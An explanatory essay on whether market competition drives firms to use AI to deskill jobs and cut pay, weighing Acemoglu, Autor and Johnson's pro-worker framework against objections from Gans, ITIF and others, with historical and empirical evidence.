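# How competition can push firms to use AI to lower the pay and quality of human jobs

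## What the argument claims

Employers can use artificial intelligence (AI) to help workers do more, or to get the same work from people with less skill and less say over the job, for less pay. Some labour researchers and economists worry that the second use can spread through a whole industry, even where managers dislike it, because a firm that refuses may lose business to competitors that adopt it. Others doubt that this happens often, or that AI is the cause when it does.

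Newspapers offer a simple example of the choice. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, a report by Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, describes how the Washington Post said it would hire more "nonprofessional writers" and have an AI editor coach them, then laid off a large number of professional staff a few months later. Mateescu and colleagues do not say that the tool caused the layoffs. Their evidence comes from press coverage, earlier research and interviews with 21 experts, so it illustrates a possible use of AI but does not show how many firms have chosen it.

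A newspaper could also give the same AI editor to its experienced reporters, to catch mistakes and tighten drafts, leaving them more time for reporting. The paper would then still depend on people who know a subject and can judge a source. If it uses the software to coach amateurs instead, it needs that expertise less and can pay its writers less. Which use earns more depends on whether readers notice the difference and on what rival papers do.

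### The five premises

Critics attack the argument at different points, so it helps to set out its steps separately.

1. Firms can choose among uses of AI, and some of the profitable uses lower pay or job quality.
2. Some of these uses let cheaper, less expert workers do the job.
3. Some weaken the bargaining position of the workers who stay.
4. Competition makes other firms follow.
5. Rising demand for what the firms sell, competition between employers for workers, and legal or negotiated rules do not fully offset the harm.

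Premises 2 and 3 describe separate ways the harm in premise 1 can happen, and the argument needs only one of them in any given industry. Premise 4 extends the argument from one firm to its whole industry. Without it, good reporters could leave a newspaper that hires amateurs and work somewhere else. The word "fully" matters in premise 5 because someone can accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion if they expect growth and a tight job market to make up the whole loss.

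Premise 1 is probably the easiest to accept. *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, in World Commerce Review, gives the example of a head-worn device. Workers gain autonomy if they receive information through it and make their own decisions, but a manager could also use it to dictate each step. Firms do not make such choices alone. Greco (2023) describes research on call centres in Germany and Norway, where worker representatives managed to protect staff privacy when employers brought in software to monitor and manage staff. Whether AI automates work (takes it over) or augments it (raises what a worker can do) does not determine who gains, because the coached amateur can do more than before while the professional may still lose.

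The argument does not depend on mass unemployment either. The Economic Policy Institute's *In the age of AI, new report explains how policymakers can empower workers* states that AI is highly unlikely to cause mass joblessness, but that its use at work has been accompanied by discrimination and unsafe conditions.

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, also raises a serious objection to the whole argument. It argued in 2024 that technology by itself is largely neutral in how it divides income between employers and workers. Employers who already have more power than their workers can use new tools to claim more of what a firm produces, but the institute sees that imbalance of power as the underlying problem. It therefore recommends general remedies, such as stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment. It sees little use in national rules about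 particular workplace uses of AI, though it does not object to unions bargaining over them.

Much of the argument depends on whether a tool can shift bargaining power by itself. If workers' bargaining power comes only from law, unions and the state of the job market, then AI is one more tool in the long-running contest between employers and workers. But if a tool lets a novice do what only an expert could do last year, the expert has less bargaining power this year even though no law has changed. Premises 2 and 3 assume that tools weaken workers' position in this way on a scale that matters, and the institute has given good reasons to ask for evidence of it.

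### Job quality and bargaining terms

Job quality means what a job offers its holder: pay, security, control over the work, a bearable pace, and prospects. *Job quality*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists three official dimensions: earnings quality, labour market security and the working environment. Earnings quality covers both how much people earn and how evenly earnings are distributed, so a rise in average pay that goes to a few people may not improve it. Labour market security combines the risk of unemployment, its likely length, and how much of the lost income public insurance would replace. The working environment covers the non-economic side of the job, including how heavy its demands are and how much say the worker has in meeting them.

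The OECD's researchers designed the framework in *Measuring and Assessing Job Quality* to compare countries and social groups, and it cannot show what one firm's software did to one job. But it helps state a complaint precisely, because its dimensions can change independently. Mateescu and colleagues report that Amazon simulates warehouse operations with artificial data and uses the simulations to set performance benchmarks. If such a benchmark rose while the hourly wage stayed the same, earnings quality would look unchanged even though the job got worse.

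AI seldom changes all of a job at once. A job is made up of tasks, each of which a person or a machine may do. An editor's tasks, for example, include trimming paragraphs and talking nervous reporters through legal threats. If a tool does the trimming, the editor may have more time for those conversations, or the publisher may decide it no longer needs such a skilled editor.

The remaining terms describe how a worker and a firm divide the value of the work. Suppose an editor's work brings a newspaper $40 an hour. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would get if the two did not deal with each other. The editor's is another job, worth $22 an hour after counting the trouble of moving. The newspaper's is a replacement who would do the same work for $34 an hour, including hiring and training. Any wage between $22 and $34 leaves both sides better off than parting. At a wage of $30,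 the editor earns a worker rent of $8 an hour, the part of the reward beyond what it would take to keep the editor in the job.

Bargaining position is a worker's ability to win a share of the value the job creates, and it depends on both sides' outside options. If an AI tool lets a novice do the same work for $26 an hour, all costs included, the newspaper has no reason to pay the editor more than that, so the editor's rent falls to $4 at most. The editor is as skilled as before, and other employers still offer $22. Once those employers buy the tool too, their offers may also fall, and premise 4 then begins to feed back into premise 3.

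Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay less than a worker's output is worth because the worker has few other job options. The economist Alan Manning argued in 2003 that this power does not require a single employer, as the term literally implies, and the Economic Policy Institute builds on his account. Changing jobs requires searching and applying, and it may mean a new commute, new child care, different health insurance and the loss of familiar colleagues. None of these obstacles stops everybody from moving, but together they let an employer hold pay down. The editor above may face some of this power, since the wage is $10 below the value of the work, and still earn a rent, because a rent is measured against the worker's next best option.

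Rents also arise because employers need workers to work hard as well as show up. The institute cites a 1985 argument by the economist Samuel Bowles that a firm can get effort by watching workers closely or by paying them enough that losing the job would hurt. Both cost money, so software that makes watching cheaper could shrink rents without replacing any workers.

### Where the phrase comes from

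The phrase "race to the bottom" began as a complaint about American company law. In *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933), chain-store companies challenged a Florida law before the U.S. Supreme Court because it raised a retailer's licence fees with the number of its stores. The majority ruled partly for the companies. Justice Louis Brandeis would have upheld the fees. To explain why a state might want to restrain large corporations, he described how the states had stopped doing so.

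States once capped the size of business corporations. New York's limit on capital was $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. New Jersey wanted the revenue from company charters, so it offered looser terms, including the right of one corporation to own shares in others. In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. Companies kept choosing New Jersey anyway. In the first seven months of 1899 it chartered 1,336 new corporations with a combined authorised capital of more than $2 billion, and in 1901 New York rewrote its corporation law again.

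Brandeis (1933) wrote in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* that the "race was one not of diligence but of laxity." The big industrial states had decided that keeping their limits on corporations was futile, since companies could incorporate elsewhere and carry on business as before. They had not decided that the limits were wrong. Premise 4 draws on this part of the story. Brandeis also wrote that Floridians might believe the chain store was turning independent tradesmen into clerks.

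The wording closest to today's came later, in 1974, when the law professor William Cary accused the states of a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders from managers. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that this same competition between states gave shareholders what they wanted. Ahdieh (2012) contrasts the two views as a race to the bottom and a "race to the top".

As Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) explain in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, the French statesman Jacques Necker outlined the logic of this argument, as it applies to labour standards, in 1788, and it later contributed to the creation of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The preamble to the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* states that a nation that fails to adopt humane labour conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs.

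American lawyers applied the same reasoning to firms during the New Deal of the 1930s. One argument for federal labour law from those years, which appears in the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Children of the Rich and Children of the Poor* (2025), was that most employers wanted to treat labour fairly and that a ban on substandard conditions would protect them from competitors who ran sweatshops. Congress described such conditions as "an unfair method of competition in commerce" in the *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*.

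### Three tests for a race

Pay falls for many reasons, and most of them are not races. A race to the bottom has to pass three tests.

1. Each firm gains by cutting the standard, whatever its rivals do.
2. A firm that holds back loses business.
3. The end state is worse than the one that shared restraint would have produced.

Pay cuts often fail test 1. If a newspaper cuts wages while its rivals do not, its best people leave, and the cut may cost more than it saves. AI can make it easier to replace those people with less expert staff, so that the cut is profitable even when rivals keep their wages up.

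Test 2 rules out a different case. The only large employer in a small town may gain by paying less, but no competitor will take its customers if it decides not to. That is monopsony power without a race, and such an employer could afford to behave better. Some of what the Economic Policy Institute objects to may well be of this kind. A minimum wage could help in both situations, but an appeal to the employer's conscience has a chance only in the small town. (Exactly when competition punishes restraint is a question for models of how firms compete.)

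Labour standards can decline in several countries at once without those countries competing to lower them. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that labour standards in one country moved with standards elsewhere, more in enforcement than in the text of the laws. This pattern alone does not show a race to the bottom, because the standards may be rising together. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested whether countries cut protections after their close export competitors had let theirs deteriorate, and found no evidence that they did. Im and McLaren (2021) found little sign that globalisation either strengthens or weakens labour rights.

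These results are about governments and apply only loosely to firms, because a firm that loses enough customers closes, while a government survives the loss of some export orders. The method applies better. To show an AI race among firms, a researcher would need evidence that firms cut pay or job quality because their rivals had. A general fall in pay after AI arrives would not be enough. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also consider the possibility of "regulatory chill", in which competition stops standards from rising without pushing them down. Among firms, the equivalent would be a newspaper that would like to give the AI editor to its reporters and pay them more for better work, but does not dare to while its rivals are cutting costs.

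Test 3 must specify who is worse off. Suppose every newspaper switches to coached amateurs, costs fall, and readers do not mind. Professional writers lose, while publishers either keep the savings or are forced by competition to pass them on to readers and advertisers through lower prices. This is a race to the bottom for the writers, but whether it is worse overall depends on how their loss is weighed against other people's gains.

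In other versions of the argument, the firms lose too. Readers might stop trusting all newspapers, even the careful ones, or the trade might run short of experienced people because no firm had paid to train them. Mateescu and colleagues raise a similar worry about film and television, where studios' use of AI for the work of writers' assistants may break the usual path into a writing career. Each studio saves an assistant's salary, but all of them will want experienced writers later. Freelancers are both the firm and the worker. The same report describes gig workers and independent musicians using AI to take on more work, while the competition around them speeds up because others are doing the same.

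Who loses also affects who will support a remedy. If firms also lose, many of them would probably welcome a common rule, as the New Deal lawyers said fair employers would. If only workers lose, firms have a strong reason to resist such a rule, and customers who benefit from lower prices may side with them.

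## Automation and augmentation, and where the line between them falls

The labels "automation" and "augmentation" do not settle who gains from a tool. Three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed a finer division, based on how a tool changes the value of expertise, the know-how that a valuable task requires and that few people have.

How much a job pays depends a great deal on how few people can do it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both keep people safe in traffic, but guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days. A controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship, so crossing guards cannot fill in when an airport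 is short of controllers.

### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types and consider how each affects productivity, the value of expertise and the labour share (the fraction of income or value added that goes to workers).

| Type | Example | Productivity | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
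|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Rises | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Rises | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
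| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Rises | Rises | Rises | Yes |

A labour-augmenting tool makes people faster at what they already do, but it can still lower their pay. An electrician who installs 10 metres of cable an hour at $6 a metre brings in $60 an hour. With an electric stripper, the electrician can install 15 metres an hour. If competition then pushes the price down to $5 a metre, the electrician brings in $75 an hour, but at $3.50 a metre, only $52.50. A capital-augmenting improvement, such as a better stripper, works the same way. Neither type moves tasks from people to machines, so the labour share hardly changes. Acemoglu and colleagues add that workers as a whole can gain from better machines even when the workers who use them lose.

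Automating technology moves tasks from workers to machines. Once a robot lays the cable, electricians no longer get that work, however much demand for cabling grows. Productivity rises, though only a little in so-so automation, and a larger share of the proceeds goes to the machines' owners. How much expertise loses its value depends on the task. The robot destroys the value of years of training if cable-laying took that long to learn, but installers lose little if they learned it in an afternoon. Word processors and AI both automate some of a screenwriter's work. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time at the keyboard, but went on strike in 2023 partly to resist AI, which threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for.

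An expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do tasks once reserved for experts. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen in moments. This used to require someone to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The medical technician benefits, but the other workers' expertise becomes less scarce unless they can move on to harder work.

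Technology that creates new tasks avoids this trade-off. For example, computer networks and sensor-controlled lighting made the wiring of buildings more complicated, so electricians needed expertise that hardly anyone had before. This change took no work from other people, and the new tasks went to workers instead of machines, so Acemoglu and colleagues call only this type of technology "unambiguously pro-worker". They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work did not always reach the people who needed it. After 1980, automation heavily affected factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more formal education.

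### Three tools for the same repair job

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with aircraft mechanics, who numbered 161,000 in the United States in 2024 and had median pay of $79,000. They imagine three AI tools that could help an airline keep its aircraft safe at lower cost.

The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified technician through each step. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the work. This is deskilling, which means redesigning a job so it needs less skill, judgment or discretion. An airline would have no good reason to keep paying mechanics' wages for skills it no longer needs, so pay would fall even if the airline hired more technicians.

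The second is an Assistant for trained mechanics. A mechanic uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data, and the tool suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. It helps mechanics take on rarer and harder faults, which should make their training worth more. But it also lets junior mechanics do some of the work that only senior ones did before, so senior mechanics may face new competition.

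Liftoff, the third tool, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and almost nobody does it yet, so the trainees gain without undercutting anyone.

Liftoff's advantage would not last, because its trainees would become incumbents and a Liftoff II might help a new group compete with them. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this but say it worries them less, because "most people dislike competition in practice". A technology's type also depends on timing, since the same software could be new task-creating in an empty field and expertise-levelling ten years later.

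The line between automation and levelling is also unclear. The Automator lets people with little training do a mechanic's job, much as the oximeter does for medical technicians. Acemoglu and colleagues class it as pure automation, but they acknowledge that it would open the trade to people who would otherwise take lower-paid work, and say that most real technologies mix several types.

Even the gap between the Automator and the Assistant may narrow as AI improves. A tool that advises an expert can be useful while it still makes mistakes, because the expert catches them, but it has to be right almost every time to replace the expert. As the Assistant gets better, the airline has less reason to pay someone to check it.

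### The objection from scarcity

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that the definition of a pro-worker tool contains a paradox, because it requires the tool to make people more capable and also make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and it becomes less scarce as a tool makes more people capable. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, but their advantage faded once schools taught everyone. Universal education would therefore fail to meet the definition, yet Gans has never heard anyone say that it was not pro-worker. He regards expertise-levelling tools as plainly good for the same reason.

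Gans accepts that levelling expertise could reduce workers' total income, just as an industry makes less profit when competition replaces a monopoly, but he objects to counting this against the technology. He also doubts that anyone can reliably tell in advance which tools will level expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a classroom tool that would identify each pupil's difficulties and suggest groups and lesson plans to the teacher. They expect it to make teachers' expertise more valuable. Gans replies that it might let more people teach well, and so level expertise. He wants economists to begin by identifying a market failure, as they did with fossil fuels, whose price left out the cost of pollution.

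Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this objection. They class levelling tools as ambiguous, and they write that technologies outside their definition are "not necessarily socially undesirable". Universal education would therefore count as ambiguous rather than bad for workers. They also want to loosen occupational licensing so that nurse practitioners could do more of what doctors do, which suggests that they aren't trying to protect experts from competition.

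They could add that capability and scarcity conflict only if demand does not grow. Liftoff makes more people capable, but in a field that is short of them. They could also use their own distinction between broad skills and expertise in a narrow domain. Literacy is a broad skill that people take from job to job. A technician who follows the Automator's instructions may learn very little, and the ability stays with the airline when the technician leaves.

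They do suggest possible market failures. For example, firms may automate well-paid tasks to capture workers' rents even when this lowers productivity. If this is common, it is the kind of failure Gans asks for. His criticism is stronger against using "pro-worker" as a guide for policy. A government that supported only unambiguously pro-worker tools would pass over a cheap diagnostic device that raised pay for many medical assistants but lowered it for a few specialists.

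Levelling could also do a lot of good by reducing wage inequality. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates a model of the American labour market from workers' career histories. It separates automation and augmentation from "simplification", in which AI lowers the skill a task requires. Simplification is close to expertise-levelling. In the paper's scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of a high wage (the 90th percentile) to a low one (the 10th) falls by 24 percent. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality, while automation and augmentation account for most of the rise in average wages.

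These results favour Gans's view of workers as a whole. But the occupations that gain the most jobs are often the ones whose relative wages fall the most, which is the loss to incumbents that Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind. The average gain also shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent when Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for lower-skill workers, although the wage ratio still falls by 15 percent. They also assume a perfectly competitive labour market, in which each worker's wage equals what that worker adds to output. The model therefore cannot test whether employers would hold pay below that level instead of passing the gains on to workers.

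The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a blunter attack in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026). It accuses Acemoglu and colleagues of rejecting four of the five types, and of applying a standard by which nobody should have developed the tractor. This is unfair, since they treat three of those four as ambiguous and say that nothing is fundamentally wrong with automation. ITIF is more convincing when it argues that displacement rarely ends a person's working life. In the latest official American survey it cites, about 66 percent of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, and most of those with new full-time jobs earned as much as before or more. But that earnings comparison leaves out the roughly one third who were not working, as well as those who found only part-time jobs.

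ITIF also argues that many jobs are dull or physically hard, and that people would be better off if machines did more of that work. The five types do not capture this benefit well. A machine that lifts heavy boxes can improve the quality of a packer's job by making it much more bearable, but the framework would show no gain for the packer because the value of anyone's expertise would be unchanged.

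### When one worker's automation helps another

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) made a related case earlier in *The Turing Transformation*, a companion to their *Science* article "Do we want less automation?" They argue that automating one worker's task often augments another worker, so they reject the advice that AI researchers should build tools to augment people instead of automating their tasks.

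In their model, a job has two tasks, and the firm needs both done. Only skilled workers do the first task well, while anyone can do the second. In an invented example, one skilled worker and two unskilled workers each have two hours to offer, and any of them could earn $30 an hour elsewhere. The skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces $100 of output, so the pay for those two hours falls between $60 and $100. The two unskilled workers earn $60 each outside the industry.

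Then an AI tool takes over the skilled task, which automates the skilled worker's expertise and augments the other two workers. All three can now spend both hours on the easy task. Each produces $90 after the cost of the tool and some loss from splitting up the job. If firms compete for workers and pay out the full $90, the two unskilled workers gain $30 each and the skilled worker loses at most $10. Total pay rises from at most $220 to $270.

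This good result requires other workers who can enter the job. If the skilled worker were the only one available, pay could fall from $100 to $90. It also requires firms to bid against each other for staff. If they could keep paying $30 an hour, the newcomers would gain nothing, the skilled worker's pay would drop to $60, and the firms would keep the remaining $90. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to capture the value. They note that even the threat of adopting AI can weaken skilled workers in a negotiation.

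Most London taxi drivers studied for three to four years to memorise the city's streets, and now anyone with a phone can find the best route. The drivers lost an advantage, while many other people gained a way to earn money by driving. Something similar could happen in medicine, where an AI that diagnosed illness might reduce the value of doctors' central skill and let nurses do much more. In 2021, the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and 3 million for registered nurses.

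Augmentation can also widen inequality. Computers and the internet did things that people could not do, so Agrawal and colleagues count them mainly as augmentation. But both helped well-educated workers most, and computers reduced the number of middle-wage jobs.

Acemoglu and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion of ride-hailing. By their calculation, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while drivers' average earnings fell from 67 percent to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. They take the increase as a sign that the new drivers preferred this work to their alternatives. They still decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it made existing drivers' knowledge less valuable.

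Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), draw the line in a way that brings the two sides closer. What he calls automation removes the need for expertise but may leave the labour, as in ride-hailing. Collaboration removes supporting tasks and keeps the expertise, as in accounting. AI exposure, a measure of how far an occupation's tasks could be or are being done with AI, does not distinguish between these cases. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, add that neither outcome is inherently good or bad. The remaining disagreement is largely about how to weigh incumbents' losses against newcomers' gains, which economic theory cannot settle.

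### The same app as coach or supervisor

Some tools could either automate or augment work without any change to the software. A start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities developed Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for custodians. It turns work orders into prompts suited to each worker, and can explain which product removes a grease stain and show a video of the technique. It also uses computer vision to check whether the cleaning meets the contract, and directs the worker back to anything unfinished.

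Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the app's technology does not differ much from that of another tool, Empowerment Companion. They call Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker because its designers want to support workers' autonomy, but they do not call Flex pro-worker because Amazon apparently uses it for central control. They say they do not know which design works better, and they cannot rule out that employers will find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they run it like Flex.

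Intention is an unreliable basis for classifying a tool because it can change quickly. A cleaning company might buy the assistant to coach its staff, lose a contract to a cheaper rival, and then start using the inspection records to dismiss slow workers. More useful criteria would be whether custodians can ignore a prompt, who sees a failed check, and what happens to the worker afterwards. Outsiders can observe these things, and a contract or law can regulate them.

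### New tasks that pay badly

AI has also created new tasks, because companies need people to rate AI systems' answers, label data and test for failures. If new tasks are the only clearly good category, this work should be promising.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and in-depth interviews with 15. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer, and 25 percent relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. At the median wage and paid hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would lower the effective wage to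 about $13.60 an hour.

Of these workers, 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own.

A survey of 160 people, run by organisations that campaign on the issue, cannot establish what data workers earn on average. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say the industry is driving a "race to the bottom", but they measured working conditions and did not test whether firms cut pay because their rivals had. Their figures still show that new tasks can come with poor pay and little security.

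Acemoglu and colleagues have a possible reply. They distinguish "new work", which demands new expertise, from "more work", which only adds to the amount of work. They consider most of the 1.5 million jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024 closer to "more work", because warehouse picking and delivery needed abilities that many people already had or could learn quickly. Some data work may also fit that category.

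That reply may be circular. If a task counts as new only when it pays well, then "new tasks raise pay" is true by definition. Avoiding this requires measuring expertise separately from wages. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe data work as critical and skilled. If they are right about even part of it, the low pay for that part must have a cause other than a lack of expertise, such as the chains of contractors through which technology companies hire these workers. New expertise may give workers some bargaining power, but it doesn't guarantee them a share of the value it creates.

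### Augmentation that wears away skill

A tool can also augment a worker this year and leave the same worker less capable later. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this with a formula for what a worker produces:

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here u is how intensively the worker uses AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (for everything), and S is the worker's skill. The first part is the worker's own contribution. In the second part, α is what the tool adds for any user, and β is how much more it adds for a skilled one. The γ term makes each increase in use add less than the last, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

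Skill grows with practice and fades when AI does the work. In the long run, a worker who leaves half of the work to AI ends up with half of their potential skill.

In this example, a worker's full skill produces 1 unit of output, α and β equal 1, and the remaining values come from one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations. A decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill, and who cares somewhat more about output now than later, would set u at one eighth. Output immediately rises by 11 percent, then declines as skill fades. It drops below its original level after about seven years and settles almost 2 percent below it. The decision-maker already expects this loss and values the early gains more, so a warning about skill erosion would not change the decision.

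A worker who makes that choice freely may be content with it. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for a worse outcome, in which the worker's lifetime welfare is lower than it would have been without AI. They show that this can happen when a manager chooses the level of use, but not when workers choose it themselves and have the same goals as the firm. In another illustration, a manager who expects to stay three years sets u at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 75 percent of its potential under the manager's choice, compared with 86 percent under the worker's own. The worker may also need that skill to find another job, but that gives the firm no reason to preserve it.

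The model also complicates the hopeful view that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. When a tool helps novices much more than experts, novices use it more heavily and practise less. Under some conditions, they eventually lose all their skill while experienced colleagues keep practising and reach their full potential, so the gap narrows at first but then becomes permanent.

Caosun and Aral build skill loss into their model by assuming that using AI always displaces practice. They cite early evidence for this, including a year-long study of cancer specialists whose judgment gradually worsened as they used AI support. But the model doesn't cover a tool that teaches, like the imaginary Assistant with its practice cases. Caosun and Aral also suggest ways to reduce skill loss, such as having junior lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version. This is slower, so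 a manager under pressure for quick results may well refuse.

For a newspaper's reporters, much depends on which tasks the AI editor takes over. Their expertise probably keeps its value if the editor tidies sentences and leaves them to judge which claims need a second source. If it makes those judgments well enough for amateurs to produce copy the paper will print, the reporters face many more competitors. How the publisher uses the tool also matters. Reporters who write their own first drafts and can overrule the software get practice that they would lose if they spent all day approving its drafts.

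## Lower pay because more people can do the work

Under Premise 2, some uses of AI let cheaper, less expert workers do a job, which can lower pay. A tool takes over the part of the job that was hard to learn, so new staff need less training and more people can apply. Employers can then fill vacancies for less, and pay falls, probably first in offers to new staff and later for everyone. Employment may grow at the same time, because cheaper work attracts more customers.

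Several things can stop an AI tool from lowering pay in this way. If the tool takes over the easy part of the job rather than the hard part, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it. The law may keep newcomers out even when they no longer need the training, for example by requiring a certified mechanic to sign for an aircraft repair. Customers may also keep paying extra for a name they trust.

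### Which tasks the machine takes

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, yet the two jobs went in opposite directions between 1980 and 2018.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Change | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

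These US figures, adjusted for inflation, come from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which attributes the contrast to the tasks left for people to do. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that call for specialised knowledge, so fewer people could do their job than before. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing, so many more people could do theirs.

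Autor and Thompson build a model on this idea. They rank tasks by the expertise they require, and a worker with expertise e can do any task up to rank e. Each job combines expert tasks of different ranks, up to rank j, with generic tasks that need no training, such as greeting customers. Machines can do the expert tasks up to rank m, and each worker must do the rest of the job.

- While m is below j, only people with expertise of at least j can hold the job. Its pay rises as m rises, because machines do more of the supporting work and make the expert more productive.
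- When m reaches j, the last expert task is gone and anyone can hold the job. Its pay drops at once to the level of jobs that need no expertise.

A worker can gain from automation for years and then suddenly lose, as an aircraft mechanic might if their AI assistant kept improving.

Autor and Thompson measured expertise separately from pay by scoring the words in official job descriptions. They reasoned that specialists develop short terms for things outsiders seldom discuss. A word scores high if it is rare in ordinary reading and makes the subject of the text easy to guess. "Elasticity" scores high because it usually appears in writing about economics, while "pernicious" is rare but appears in writing about almost anything. A task's expertise is the average score of its words, and an occupation's is the average across its tasks.

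They then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Because the two sets of descriptions use different words for the same work, they used software to match tasks by meaning.

The measure has some odd errors, such as scoring executives too low because their job descriptions contain vague phrases like "improve efficiency". But it accounts for about a third of the variation in average pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018.

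On this measure, pay rose by about 18 percent for each standard deviation increase in the expertise an occupation required. But an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent lower employment over a decade. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that gained tasks tended to grow.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also tried to isolate the effect of computers. They calculated how the expertise each occupation required in 1977 would have changed if all its routine tasks had vanished. Relative pay later fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the hard ones, and rose where they had been the easy ones. The evidence on employment is weaker, because the expected pattern is clear only when they leave out four occupations where employment collapsed, including telephone operators. They also acknowledge that the number of accounting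 clerks may have fallen simply because more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping.

An occupation's average pay can fall without anyone taking a pay cut if newcomers with less expertise earn less than existing workers, which is a more serious problem for premise 2. Autor and Thompson think that both the mix of workers and the pay of existing workers changed, but they cannot separate the two effects with confidence. If the change in mix explains most of the fall, experienced inventory clerks' pay fell by much less than 13 percent.

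The more hopeful half of the theory also has support. Proofreaders once spent much of their time comparing manuscripts with printed proofs. Digital publishing removed that work, and the job became more like copy-editing, with fewer qualified candidates and higher wages, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). There is early evidence of a similar effect from AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which found that wages rose slightly more for jobs in which AI could do the lower-skill tasks in the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

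### Pins and looms

Employers had ways to buy less skill long before computers. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage described a pin factory where ten people each did a different step, for between 4½ and 72 pence a day. Dividing the work let the owner pay for only the skill that each step needed. If the best-paid worker had done every step, just as quickly, the labour in a pound of pins would have cost 3¾ times as much.

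Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made this principle central to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. Managers then hold the knowledge of the trade, and workers in factories and offices are left with tasks that almost anyone can learn. He saw this deskilling as the general tendency of work under capitalism.

Braverman's claim doesn't hold as a general rule, since the same technology raised the skill needed in one of the two clerk jobs and lowered it in the other. But Babbage's factory also shows a weakness in Autor and Thompson's model, which assumes that a worker must do all of a job's remaining tasks because splitting them up would be inefficient. An employer that can split them may keep one specialist for the hard problems and give the rest to lower-paid staff. AI could make this easier by sorting the cases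 and briefing whoever takes over.

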